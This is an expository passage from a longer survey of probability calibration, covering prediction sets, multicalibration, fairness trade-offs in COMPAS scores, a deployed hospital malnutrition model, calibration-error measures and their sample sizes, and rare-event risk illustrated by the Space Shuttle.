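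Their medical example uses chest X-rays and four possible actions: doing nothing, prescribing antibiotics, quarantining the patient, or testing further. Doing nothing has a utility of 10 if the patient is healthy and 0 if the patient has COVID-19, while further testing has utilities of 4 and 8. If a calibrated model gives a 70% chance that the patient is healthy and a 30% chance of COVID-19, doing nothing has an expected utility of 7.0 and testing 5.2, so someone who maximises expected utility does nothing. A prediction set with 98% coverage would have to include both possibilities. A cautious user, who chooses the action with the best worst case, then tests, because the worst case is 4 for testing, 0 for doing nothing, and less than 4 for antibiotics or quarantine.

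Kiyani and colleagues proved that this procedure loses nothing for a user who wants to maximize the utility they can secure with a given probability, known in finance as value at risk. But the sets have to suit the user's utilities, and a generic set may be needlessly cautious. In their experiment, acting as if the calibrated probabilities were the true ones gave the highest average utility, consistent with the theorem, but it also meant doing nothing for more than 60% of the patients who had COVID-19. Their method reduced this to below 10% while lowering average utility by less than 5%.

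Much of the apparent strength of this case against expected utility comes from the table of utilities, which the researchers built with help from an AI system. If the only possibilities are that the patient is healthy or has COVID-19, those utilities make doing nothing the better choice until the probability of COVID-19 reaches 43%, a threshold few doctors would accept. If missing a case were worth −50 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to about 9%, and a user of calibrated probabilities would test far more often. The case for prediction sets is more persuasive when people can say which results they want to avoid but not how bad those results are relative to the others.

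The 98% guarantee is still an average over all patients, so the sets may miss the truth much more often for some kinds of patient than for others. Value at risk also ignores how bad the remaining 2% of results are. If COVID-19 has a 1% chance, the set may omit it, and the cautious user will then do nothing, however terrible a missed case would be. Someone who maximises expected utility would test if the harm were great enough.

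More recent work tries to combine the approaches or strengthen the guarantee. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) again uses expected loss, but calculates it for the worst distribution of outcomes that the sets' coverage allows. Kiyani and colleagues suggested a guarantee that would hold separately for each action, so that failures could not fall mostly on untreated patients. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) takes up that problem. Even this guarantee would apply to a group of patients rather than to each individual.

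## Calibration for subgroups and for individual cases

A model can be calibrated and still give every person the wrong risk. For example, a model might give each of 1,000 people a 10% risk of an illness when half of them face a 5% risk and half face 15%. About 25 people in the first half and 75 in the second would fall ill, for a total of about 100 in 1,000, which matches the predicted 10%.

The error matters whenever the risk threshold lies between 5% and 15%. At a threshold of 8%, a doctor treats all 1,000 people, including 500 who would be better off without treatment. At 12%, the doctor treats nobody, although 500 people would benefit. The "no regrets" guarantee still holds, but it does little for a patient whose blood test would have shown which half they belong to.

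### The reference-class problem

The 5% and 15% figures are an improvement on 10%, but they are also frequencies in groups, of 500 people each. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) give the example of an insurer that wants to know the probability that Alice will die within a year. The insurer can count deaths among women her age with high blood pressure. It could also account for her weight, job or vaccination history, and each choice would generally give a different frequency. If it used everything known about Alice, the group would contain too few other people to estimate a frequency.

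Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who named it, wrote in 1949 that an individual event belongs to many classes, "from which different probabilities will result". In medicine, valid risk models that use different risk factors can give the same patient very different risks, according to *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010). The paper argues that the patient may have no single true risk.

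*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) sees no problem when two models give different probabilities for the same event, because it holds that probabilities are predictions of models and not facts about events. If so, neither number is the true one, but a surgeon whose two risk calculators disagree still has to decide which one to use.

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) distinguishes two approaches to individual probabilities. The first starts from group frequencies and applies them to individuals. The second starts with a probability for each individual and tests those probabilities by averaging them over groups. Most machine learning takes the second approach, but it still can't check one individual's probability directly, because each individual supplies only one outcome.

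Roth and colleagues show how severe the limit is by imagining two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose half the days at random before time began, and it always rains on those days and never on the others. A forecaster who knows only the date and the past weather can't tell which world this is. A forecast of 50% is exactly right every day in the first world, but it is off by 50 percentage points every day in the second, where the true probability is always 0% or 100%.

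An analyst may want confidence intervals for each person's probability that are valid whatever the relation between recorded features and risk. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) proves that when people's features never repeat exactly, as happens when one of them is a precise measurement, the length of such intervals cannot shrink to zero, however large the sample. Ordinary models give narrower intervals by assuming, for instance, that similar people have similar risks.

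If feature profiles repeat, *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that the intervals can be short when the sample is much larger than the square root of the number of distinct profiles. Repeats are informative because two people with the same profile always have the same outcome if every risk is 0 or 1, but differ half the time if every risk is 50%. With a million equally common profiles, a sample of 10,000 people contains about 50 matching pairs. Even then, the probability describes everyone who shares a profile.

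### Calibration within groups, and within many groups

Since nobody can check one person's probability, the practical alternative is to check groups. A model is calibrated within groups when

P(event | prediction = p, group = g) = p

for every prediction p and every group g on some list, such as men and women. Writers on fairness often say that scores with this property "mean the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. The philosopher Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that each person belongs to many groups, and that calibration by race leaves open what a score means for someone of a particular race, sex and age. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every possible group, she argues, because the cases that any other predictor gets wrong form a group of their own.

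Her objection to the slogan is sound, but the proof about perfect predictors relies on groups that nobody could recognise in time. Patients who were given a 30% risk and later fell ill form a group with an event rate of 100%, but a doctor can't tell whether a new patient will be one of them. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) excludes such groups. Its condition, multicalibration, requires a model to be approximately calibrated within every group on a long list, where a person's data are enough to show whether they belong. The list might include every group defined by a combination of four attributes, and the groups may overlap. Decision calibration also requires averages to match on chosen sets of cases, but the available actions determine those sets.

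The algorithm for achieving it is simple:

1. Start by predicting 50% for everyone, and divide the scale from 0 to 1 into narrow levels.
2. For each group and each level, compare the average prediction with the observed frequency, skipping combinations with too few people.
3. If a gap exceeds the tolerance, shift every prediction in that combination by the size of the gap, without going below 0 or above 1.
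4. Repeat until no such gap remains, then give everyone at each level that level's average prediction.

Correcting the predictions for women may spoil those for people over 70, so the search can return to the same group many times, but it must eventually end. Suppose a group makes up a share w of the population and its predictions x are too low by g on average. Adding g to each prediction changes the squared error for someone whose true probability is q from (q − x)² to (q − x − g)², a reduction of 2g(q − x) − g². Since q − x averages g, the average reduction is g² within the group, or w·g² over the whole population. If every prediction starts at 50%, the mean squared error against the true probabilities is at most 0.25, and it cannot fall below zero. If every correction involves at least 1% of the population and a gap of at least five percentage points, there can therefore be at most 10,000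 corrections.

For the thousand people with a 10% prediction, two corrections are enough: lowering the prediction to 5% for the first half and raising it to 15% for the second. Each correction reduces the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.00125, so together they lower it from 0.0900 to 0.0875.

The bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved for the number of cases with known outcomes is proportional to

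log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5),

where α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Extra groups therefore add little, and going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the bound. Precision is expensive, since halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by about 45. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by about 2.8. The computing time is a bigger obstacle for long lists, because it grows in proportion to the number of groups.

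The algorithm needs extra data partly because it decides what to check next after seeing earlier results, so it can end up "correcting" chance patterns in the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with techniques from differential privacy, which restrict how much each result reveals about the particular people in the data.

Making an existing model multicalibrated can raise its squared error only by a small amount that depends on the tolerance, and if the procedure changes the predictions a lot, they become more accurate. Gopalan and Hu add that when the list of groups is rich enough, multicalibrated predictions compete with a whole class of benchmark models on many loss functions at once. But the procedure can't make up for features that nobody recorded or outcomes that were recorded unfairly.

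Multicalibration also does not settle what Alice's risk is, since two multicalibrated models can still disagree about her. Roth and colleagues proved that such disagreements need not be common. Among all the people for whom one model's prediction is well above the other's, the average predictions also differ, say 30% against 20%, so at least one average must differ from the observed frequency. If that frequency is 22%, lowering the first model's predictions for this group by eight points makes that model more accurate. Repeating this comparison and correction leads to models that agree almost everywhere, and the amount of data needed does not depend on how complex the models are.

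Two forecasters can agree without being right, since two who both say 50% every day would agree in both rain scenarios. For the few people on whom the models still disagree, Roth and colleagues suggest consulting a panel of experts or using whichever prediction is more favourable to the person.

### Calibration and equal error rates

Many people expect a fair model to make each kind of mistake equally often in every group. Suppose a calibrated model flags everyone with a 60% prediction in two groups of 1,000 people:

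| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% prediction | 500 | 250 |
| People with a 20% prediction | 500 | 750 |
| People who have the event | 400 | 300 |
| False positive rate: share flagged among those without the event | 33% | 14% |
| False negative rate: share missed among those with the event | 25% | 50% |

Both predictions are exactly right in both groups, yet someone in Group 1 who will not have the event is more than twice as likely to be flagged. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why. Let r be the base rate, meaning the share of a group that has the event, and let the positive predictive value (PPV) be the share of flagged people who have it. Then

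false positive rate = r/(1 − r) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate).

If the PPV is the same in two groups and the base rates differ, at least one of the error rates has to differ.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that needs no cut-off. Let x be the average prediction among people without the event and y the average among people with it. In a calibrated group, the predictions add up to the number of events, so (1 − r)x + r·y = r. As long as y is below 1, this rearranges to

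x/(1 − y) = r/(1 − r).

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left-hand side is too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, with x = 0 and y = 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can nearly meet all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

Calibration does not completely rule out equal error rates, although people often summarise these results as if it did. If Group 2 had about 458 people with a 49% prediction and 542 with a 14% prediction, the model would still be calibrated, and at a 40% cut-off both error rates would match Group 1's. However, the PPV would be lower in Group 2, where 49% of the flagged people would have the event, compared with 60% in Group 1.

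### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers responded to an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and looked up who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts scores of 5 and above as higher risk and gives these results for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants:

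| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for black and white defendants, and that unequal error rates follow naturally when unbiased scoring is applied to groups with different distributions of scores. The company also argued that the error rates were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice, because a judge sees only the score and does not know who will reoffend.

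ProPublica replied that, from the defendant's side, a black defendant who would not have reoffended was about twice as likely to be rated higher risk as a white defendant who would not have, and could lose his freedom because of it. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system could be unbiased from the point of view of the person passing sentence but biased from the defendant's. ProPublica also argued that COMPAS rated too many black defendants as higher risk (59%, when 51% reoffended) and too few white defendants (35%, when 39% did). This last argument is weak because a perfectly calibrated model can produce the same pattern. The one in the earlier table flags 50% of Group 1, where 40% have the event, and 25% of Group 2, where 30% do.

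Northpointe was therefore mathematically right that a tool with equal PPVs could not have avoided the pattern. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the black false positive rate to the white level at the same PPV would mean missing about 70% of the black defendants who reoffend. But an unavoidable disparity can still do harm. If a higher-risk rating leads to a harsher penalty, the extra penalties fall on black defendants who would not have reoffended, and Chouldechova found a considerable gap even among people with few previous offences. She suggested that it may sometimes be better to let the PPVs differ, for instance by using separate cut-offs.

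Separate cut-offs are also unfair in one respect, because two people with the same risk can be treated differently. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend calibration with an example about weather. Over ten days, a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain each day and another city 20%. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor could complain that her city's dry days were given a much higher chance of rain than the other city's dry days, but nobody could have identified the dry days beforehand. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also concede that calibration permits real discrimination. A lender that gives every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying is calibrated for that community, but it turns away the members who would repay.

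For a court that applies one threshold to everyone, calibration within groups seems to be the minimum requirement, since otherwise the same score would justify different decisions for different groups. COMPAS met this requirement only in part. Its scores are not probabilities, so calibration here means that people with the same score reoffend equally often whatever their group. This was roughly true by race but not by sex. Among defendants with scores of 8 to 10, 47.5% of the women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. As Lily Hu argues, the meaning of a black woman's score therefore depends on whether a judge compares her with white defendants or with men.

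The data also contained a processing error that raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The error hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, but the true PPVs are presumably lower than 63% and 59%. A more basic problem is that an arrest is not the same as an offence. In the FBI figures that Chouldechova quotes, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If offenders of one race are more likely to be caught, a score can be calibrated by race for arrests but miscalibrated for crimes.

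### A malnutrition model in five hospitals

Hospitals can run the same checks on models already in use. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (Liou, Scott and colleagues, 2024) examines MUST-Plus, which has estimated inpatients' risk of malnutrition at five Mount Sinai hospitals in New York since 2020. Dietitians use its daily predictions to decide whom to see first. The study compared each patient's highest prediction with a dietitian's next diagnosis. It used data from about 49,600 patients in 2021 and 2022 to measure and correct the calibration, and from 17,278 patients in 2023 to test the correction.

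The model ranked patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.81, but its predictions were far too high. The calibration curve lay an average of 19 percentage points from the diagonal. The table also shows the observed frequency that each calibration intercept implies at a prediction of 50%.

| | Calibration intercept | Average gap | Frequency implied at a 50% prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | −1.07 | 17 points | 26% |
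| White patients | −1.17 | 20 points | 24% |
| Men | −0.88 | 15 points | 29% |
| Women | −1.49 | 24 points | 18% |

The difference between black and white patients was statistically significant but would rarely change a decision. The difference between men and women was much larger. The model overestimated women's risk the most, although dietitians diagnosed malnutrition in 21% of the women and 27% of the men.

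Liou and colleagues then applied logistic recalibration, which adjusts the intercept and the slope. In the 2023 data the average gap fell to one point overall and to one or two points in each of the four groups. The result for men and women is puzzling because the paper describes a single correction fitted to all patients together. Such a correction gives the same new prediction to a man and a woman who had the same old one, so it cannot remove a difference between them. Either the difference had shrunk by 2023, or the correction was not the same for both sexes.

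Recalibration also lowered the model's sensitivity, the share of malnourished patients it flags, from 75% to 35% overall and to 27% among women. Of 230 malnourished patients, it would have flagged about 173 before recalibration and 81 after. Specificity, the share of patients without malnutrition it leaves unflagged, rose from 74% to 93%.

Sensitivity probably fell because of the cut-offs. Each hospital had chosen one between 44% and 58% to suit the old, inflated predictions, and most of the corrected predictions fell below it. An old prediction of 50% corresponds to a corrected one of about 24%, so a cut-off near 24% should flag roughly the same patients as before. Liou and colleagues also expected a lower cut-off to restore sensitivity, but they did not test one. A hospital that recalibrates a model therefore has to reset its cut-off at the same time, preferably by weighing an unnecessary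 visit from a dietitian against a missed case.

All these figures come from patients whom a dietitian examined. Because dietitians used the predictions to choose whom to visit, patients with low predictions are probably under-represented. The study therefore cannot show how many malnourished patients went unvisited because the model ranked them too low.

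## How much data it takes to test calibration

Miscalibration in the malnutrition model at Mount Sinai was easy to detect because its predictions were 19 points off on average and the study had tens of thousands of patients. Most users want to rule out smaller errors with less data.

Suppose a model gives n patients a 10% risk, and 10% is correct. The share who have the event will still vary from sample to sample, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/n). About 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, so pinning the frequency down to within two percentage points takes

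n = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02² ≈ 860 patients.

That requires 860 patients with the same prediction. A one-point margin requires four times as many, and a two-point margin around a prediction of 50% requires about 2,400. Checking ten such groups requires many thousands of patients, and more if the patients are not independent, as when several come from one outbreak.

A doctor who uses one fixed threshold needs less data, because the doctor only has to estimate two frequencies, one among treated patients and one among untreated patients, rather than a whole calibration curve.

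### Why a perfect model shows an error

The usual estimate of the ECE sorts cases into bins by their predictions, then averages the absolute gaps between each bin's average prediction and observed frequency, weighted by the number of cases in the bin. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that this estimate can be wrong because observed frequencies vary by chance and because opposite errors within a bin can cancel out.

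Chance pushes the estimate up. Even if every prediction is right, the observed frequency in a bin will be a little above or below it, and taking absolute values turns both kinds of deviation into positive error. For a perfectly calibrated model with predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, the binned ECE averages about 0.31 × √(bins/cases):

| Cases | ECE with 10 bins | ECE with 100 bins |
|---|---|---|
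| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 3.1 points |
| 100,000 | 0.3 points | 1.0 point |

A reported expected calibration error (ECE) of three percentage points means little without the number of cases and bins. An analyst can find the right baseline by simulating outcomes with the model's own predictions as the true probabilities, computing the ECE, and repeating this a few hundred times. If the real ECE is no higher than most of the simulated ones, it is not evidence of miscalibration.

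Using fewer bins reduces the noise but hides more miscalibration. Suppose a model predicts 21% for half of the cases in a bin and 29% for the other half, and the event occurs in 25% of each half. Every prediction is four points off, yet the bin's average prediction matches its observed frequency.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, tested several rules for choosing the number of bins. For four pretrained models that judge whether a product review is positive, they compared estimates of calibration error from samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews with a reference value from 50,000. With one bin for every 20 reviews, the estimates were too high at every sample size. Ten bins worked well for only two of the four models. Another rule adds bins as long as the observed frequencies keep rising from one bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration,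 and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) adopts this rule for language models.

Chatterjee and Barber's own estimate sorts the cases by prediction, takes each case's error (the outcome minus the prediction), multiplies the errors of neighbouring cases, and averages the products. It doesn't require choosing bins. In a calibrated model, neighbouring errors are independent and average zero, so their products also average zero. If predictions in some region are all too high or all too low, neighbouring errors tend to share a sign and the average product is positive. On average, the estimate is no higher than the true mean squared miscalibration. For all four models, it came closer to the reference value than the binned estimates did.

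*V-ECE* (2026) also avoids the upward bias, but by splitting the data. It uses one part to guess where predictions are too high or too low, and the other to measure by how much. A wrong guess about the direction lowers the estimated calibration error instead of raising it. Such mistakes are most likely where the model is nearly calibrated, and there they hardly matter.

A test that looks for every possible pattern of miscalibration needs far more data than one that looks for a likely pattern. Chatterjee and Barber's test is of the first kind. By their formula, with 1,000 evenly spread predictions it has roughly an even chance of detecting a typical (root-mean-square) gap of ten points, and it needs about 14,000 to have the same chance of detecting a gap of five points. But if all the predictions are five points too high, comparing the average prediction with the overall event rate will almost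 certainly show the error in 1,000 cases, because the standard error of that difference is only 1.3 points.

### When every prediction is different

Some patterns of miscalibration cannot be detected with any amount of data. Suppose a model's predictions are all close to 50% and no two are exactly alike. In the first of two possible worlds, each case has about a 50% chance of the event. In the second, a coin flip fixed the outcome for each exact prediction in advance, so the event might always follow a prediction of 50.0132% and never follow one of 50.0133%. No sample contains the same prediction twice, so the data look the same in both worlds, as they do in Roth and colleagues' example of two rainy worlds. The mean squared miscalibration is zero in the first world and about 0.25 in the second. Any estimate gives the same answer on average in both, so it must be wrong by at least 0.125 in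 one of them. Chatterjee and Barber state a general version of this result, in which the error does not shrink as the sample grows.

The second world is far-fetched, but it rules out any guarantee that has to hold for all possible data. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) proved that a procedure that always produces models with a low ECE must usually produce models with a limited number of distinct predictions. Logistic regression and most neural networks can output too many different values to meet this requirement, but a calculator that rounds every risk to a whole percentage meets it.

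Bairaktari and colleagues proved a related impossibility about decisions. Their example is a calibrated model whose predictions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. As before, the user names a probability and loses the squared difference between it and the outcome. In a finite sample, every prediction is different, so in hindsight the user could have replaced each one with the outcome that followed, 0 or 1, and lost nothing. The swap regret on the sample is therefore the whole squared error, which is at least 1/9 and averages about 0.24 however large the sample is.

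It follows that no measure of calibration can have both of these properties:

- It is at least as large as the swap regret of anyone who takes the predictions at face value, whatever their payoffs and whatever the data.
- It shrinks to zero on larger and larger samples from a calibrated model.

The proof treats the sample as if it were the whole population. A measure with the first property must be at least 1/9 on the sample, so it cannot shrink to zero. This argument covers measures computed directly on the sample. Rossellini and colleagues also allow any other way of estimating a measure from the data, but the ECE fails their looser test too.

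The same example shows that a calibration contest can favor a less informed forecaster. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) compares a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, which lie between 1/3 and 2/3, with one who always says 50%. Without binning, the first forecaster's sample ECE is at least 1/3, while the second's is close to zero. Even a forecaster who always says 51%, and is therefore miscalibrated, scores better than the one who reports the true probabilities. Binning reduces the difference but does not remove it.

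Their alternative splits the predictions into two bins at a boundary drawn at random between 0 and 1. It adds up the errors in each bin, squares the two sums, and averages the result over all possible boundaries. Ordinary binned scores divide by the number of cases in each bin, which makes small bins noisier. Without that division, chance adds the same amount to every forecaster's expected score, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

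### Ways round the impossibility

One solution is to assume that the calibration curve does not go up and down too much. In *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) use this assumption to derive upper limits on the ECE that hold with a chosen probability for any finite sample. A curve that only rises always meets the condition. They acknowledge that no sample can verify the assumption, but a model trained to tell events from non-events should usually give higher predictions to riskier cases. For users who won't make the assumption, they suggest adding a little random noise to the model's outputs, which is guaranteed to smooth the curve.

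Rossellini and colleagues leave the predictions unchanged and give the user a weaker guarantee. They compare a user who takes the predictions at face value only with users who apply a monotone correction, which never reverses the order of two predictions. They point out that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. To calculate their measure, the cutoff calibration error, they add up outcome minus prediction for the cases in each possible range of predictions, divide each sum by the total number of cases, and take the largest absolute value. At any threshold, a monotone correction can reduce the user's average loss by at most twice this error.

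Monotone corrections can fix overconfidence, because pulling extreme predictions towards the middle keeps their order. Bairaktari and colleagues disagree, objecting that these corrections deal only with predictions that are too high or too low throughout. The restriction to monotone corrections does matter when the ranking is wrong. In a simulation where they replaced each prediction p with 1 − p, the cutoff error no longer tracked the user's regret. They also cite a result that, for a choice among k actions, swap regret is at most a constant times k times the cutoff error. A doctor who either treats or does not treat has only two actions, so the cutoff error still gives a useful bound on swap regret even if the ranking is wrong.

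Gopalan and colleagues found that the loss can still be estimated when the set of corrections includes those that cross any given level a limited number of times, however much they wiggle in between. It cannot be estimated when the set includes all gently sloping corrections. Gentle slopes usually make estimation easier, but a gently sloping correction can still make tiny wiggles around a threshold, reversing the decision over and over.

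Another approach measures the distance to calibration, which is the average change in predictions needed to make a model perfectly calibrated. For the forecaster who says 50.01% on dry days and 49.99% on rainy ones, this distance is 0.01 percentage points. But the nearest calibrated model can depend on the cases' features as well as their predictions. Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, proved that the number of cases needed to avoid overestimating the distance by more than ε is proportional to 1/ε³, and that an estimate accurate in both directions needs a sample that grows with at least the square root of the number of distinct feature profiles.

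The smooth calibration error is easier to estimate. It is the largest average that can be obtained by weighting each case's error by a function of the prediction that stays between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction does. According to *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* by Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), it is within a factor of two of the smallest distance to calibration that the predictions and outcomes allow. A sample size proportional to 1/ε² is enough to estimate it to within ε. A small value does not protect people who act on the exact predictions, as the forecaster with 50.01% and 49.99% shows. They have to add random noise to the predictions first, and the guaranteed limit on their loss is then proportional to the square root of the smooth calibration error, so an error of 0.01 gives a limit of 0.1 times a constant.

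Bairaktari and colleagues ask users to round each prediction at random to one of the two nearest points on a grid before acting on it, with odds that keep the average the same. On a grid of quarters, 30% becomes 25% four times out of five and 50% otherwise. Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), is approximately the calibration decision loss of the rounded predictions, after an allowance for rounding. It uses the grid whose spacing is about as large as the remaining error. A coarser grid would lose too much information, and a finer one would leave too few cases at each point.

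The table gives the rates that Bairaktari and colleagues list for a sample of T cases from a calibrated model.

| Measure | Who is protected | Error from sampling | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration decision loss | anyone who takes the predictions at face value | does not shrink | no amount is enough |
| Cutoff calibration error | the same users, but only against monotone corrections | 1/√T | 4 times as much |
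| Square root of smooth calibration error | anyone who adds noise first | 1/T^(1/4) | 16 times as much |
| Binned ECE with about T^(1/3) bins | anyone who rounds first | 1/T^(1/3) | 8 times as much |
| SCDL | anyone who rounds first | (log T)/√T | about 6.5 times as much starting from 1,000 cases, 5 times from 1,000,000 |

The rate for binned ECE comes from balancing two errors. With m bins and T cases, rounding moves a prediction by up to 1/m, and chance contributes about √(m/T). The two are equal when m is the cube root of T, which gives the customary ten bins for 1,000 cases. No measure that protects every user can do better than 1/√T. Even if the forecast is always 50% and the event is a fair coin toss, one outcome will lead in the sample by about 1/√T, and a user who had bet on it every time would have profited.

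These rates leave out the constants, which can be large. Rossellini and colleagues' guarantee for the cutoff error requires about 200,000 cases to ensure an estimate within five points with 95% confidence. Actual estimates vary much less than that guarantee suggests. In Bairaktari and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 cases, the cutoff error had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.6 points. SCDL usually varied less, partly because its values were smaller. For the upside-down model, it tracked regret less closely than binned ECE did. SCDL's guarantee is also loose, since an SCDL of 0.05 only limits the user's regret to about 0.16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no treatment decision, the cutoff error looks more practical than SCDL.

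### What medical statisticians do

Medical statisticians rarely use these measures. They generally assume the calibration curve is smooth and plot an estimate of it. A common method, loess, estimates the observed frequency at each prediction from nearby cases, giving the closest ones the most weight. Van Calster and colleagues recommended in 2016 that every external validation show such a curve with 95% confidence limits, along with the calibration intercept and slope. The limits apply to each point separately, so even for a perfectly calibrated model, the band will often miss the diagonal somewhere.

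Van Calster and colleagues showed in simulations that a small test sample can give a misleading estimate of calibration. They built a model on 10,000 simulated patients and tested it on new ones. With 10,000 test patients, the calibration slope was 1.00, with a standard error of 0.03. With 100, the same model had a slope of 0.75, which would suggest that its predictions were much too extreme, but the standard error was 0.27. The calibration curves varied even more than the slopes. They therefore recommended at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it to estimate the intercept and slope, and at least 200 of each for a curve.

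These are minimums for drawing a curve, and the curve may still be imprecise. With 200 events and 200 non-events, a smoother that relies on the nearest 80 patients can estimate a frequency near 50% only to within about 11 percentage points. If the event happens to 1% of patients, getting 200 events takes about 20,000 patients. In 2019, Van Calster and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to work out how the required sample size depends on the event rate. They considered it defensible to report only the intercept and slope in small datasets. The medical statistician Richard Riley and colleagues later recommended calculating the sample size instead of using fixed counts. In their method, the researcher chooses how precise the slope and the ratio of observed to expected events should be, then calculates the sample size from the expected event rate and the spread of the predictions.

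Van Calster's group advises in both papers against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which was long the standard check. The test sorts patients by predicted risk into groups, usually ten, and compares the observed and expected numbers of events in each. It adds up the squared differences, scaled by the variation expected from chance, and converts the total into a p-value. The grouping is artificial, the p-value doesn't show the size or direction of the miscalibration, and the test often misses real miscalibration.

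Suppose a model's predictions are all around 30% and all off by five points in the same direction. With 400 patients, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test would detect this error only about a quarter of the time, so a non-significant result from a small study is no evidence that a model is safe to use. A test of the average prediction alone would detect the error about 60% of the time. With 100,000 patients, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test would almost always reject a model that was one point off, even though an error that small would change few decisions, so a significant result from a large study is no reason to discard a model.

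### Rare disasters

All these methods depend on counting events. If an event has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when n × p is about 3, so after n trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on the probability is about 3/n. Supporting a claim that the risk is at most 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. One failure would raise the requirement to about 470,000 trials.

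NASA's management put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew on a flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers gave estimates as high as about 1 in 100. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster, described these estimates in an appendix to its report. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

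The Shuttle had flown 24 times before that launch without losing a crew. That record puts the upper limit on the risk of a loss per flight at about 12%, so it was compatible with every one of these estimates. The programme ended in 2011 after 135 missions and the loss of two Shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, a rate of 1 in 68 missions. If the risk on each flight had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million, compared with 39% if the risk had been 1 in 100.

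The Shuttle's record of two losses in 135 flights refutes management's figure and fits the engineers' figure well. It cannot show that the engineers were well calibrated, because it is compatible with any constant risk between about 1 in 560 and 1 in 19. The risk also wasn't constant, because NASA redesigned parts of the Shuttle after each accident. At the programme's average of 4.5 flights a year, 300,000 flights without a loss would have taken about 67,000 years.

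When a decision can't wait for enough outcomes to measure the frequency, it has to be estimated from other evidence. Feynman's appendix used the record of similar systems. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Leaving out the early flights of new designs brought this closer to 1 in 50, and he thought special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. This was a far better guide than management's number, but it matched the shuttle's final record so closely partly by luck. A booster failure destroyed Challenger, but Columbia was lost because insulating foam had damaged its wing, which the record of rocket failures didn't cover.

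Engineers can estimate much smaller probabilities from data on components, because they can test each part thousands of times and multiply the failure rates. This is valid only if the parts fail independently. Suppose that each of two seals fails on 1 flight in 1,000 and that disaster requires both to fail. If the failures are independent, the risk is one in a million. But suppose the seals fail only on the coldest 1% of flights, when each has an independent 10% chance of failing. Tests of single seals would still give a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 overall, but both would fail together on 1 flight in 10,000, which is a hundred times the risk. Multiplication also leaves out any kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

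Precursors, or near misses, happen more often than disasters. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the Shuttle's boosters on several flights before the Challenger disaster. On one flight the erosion was only a third as deep as it would need to be for a seal to fail, and managers called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

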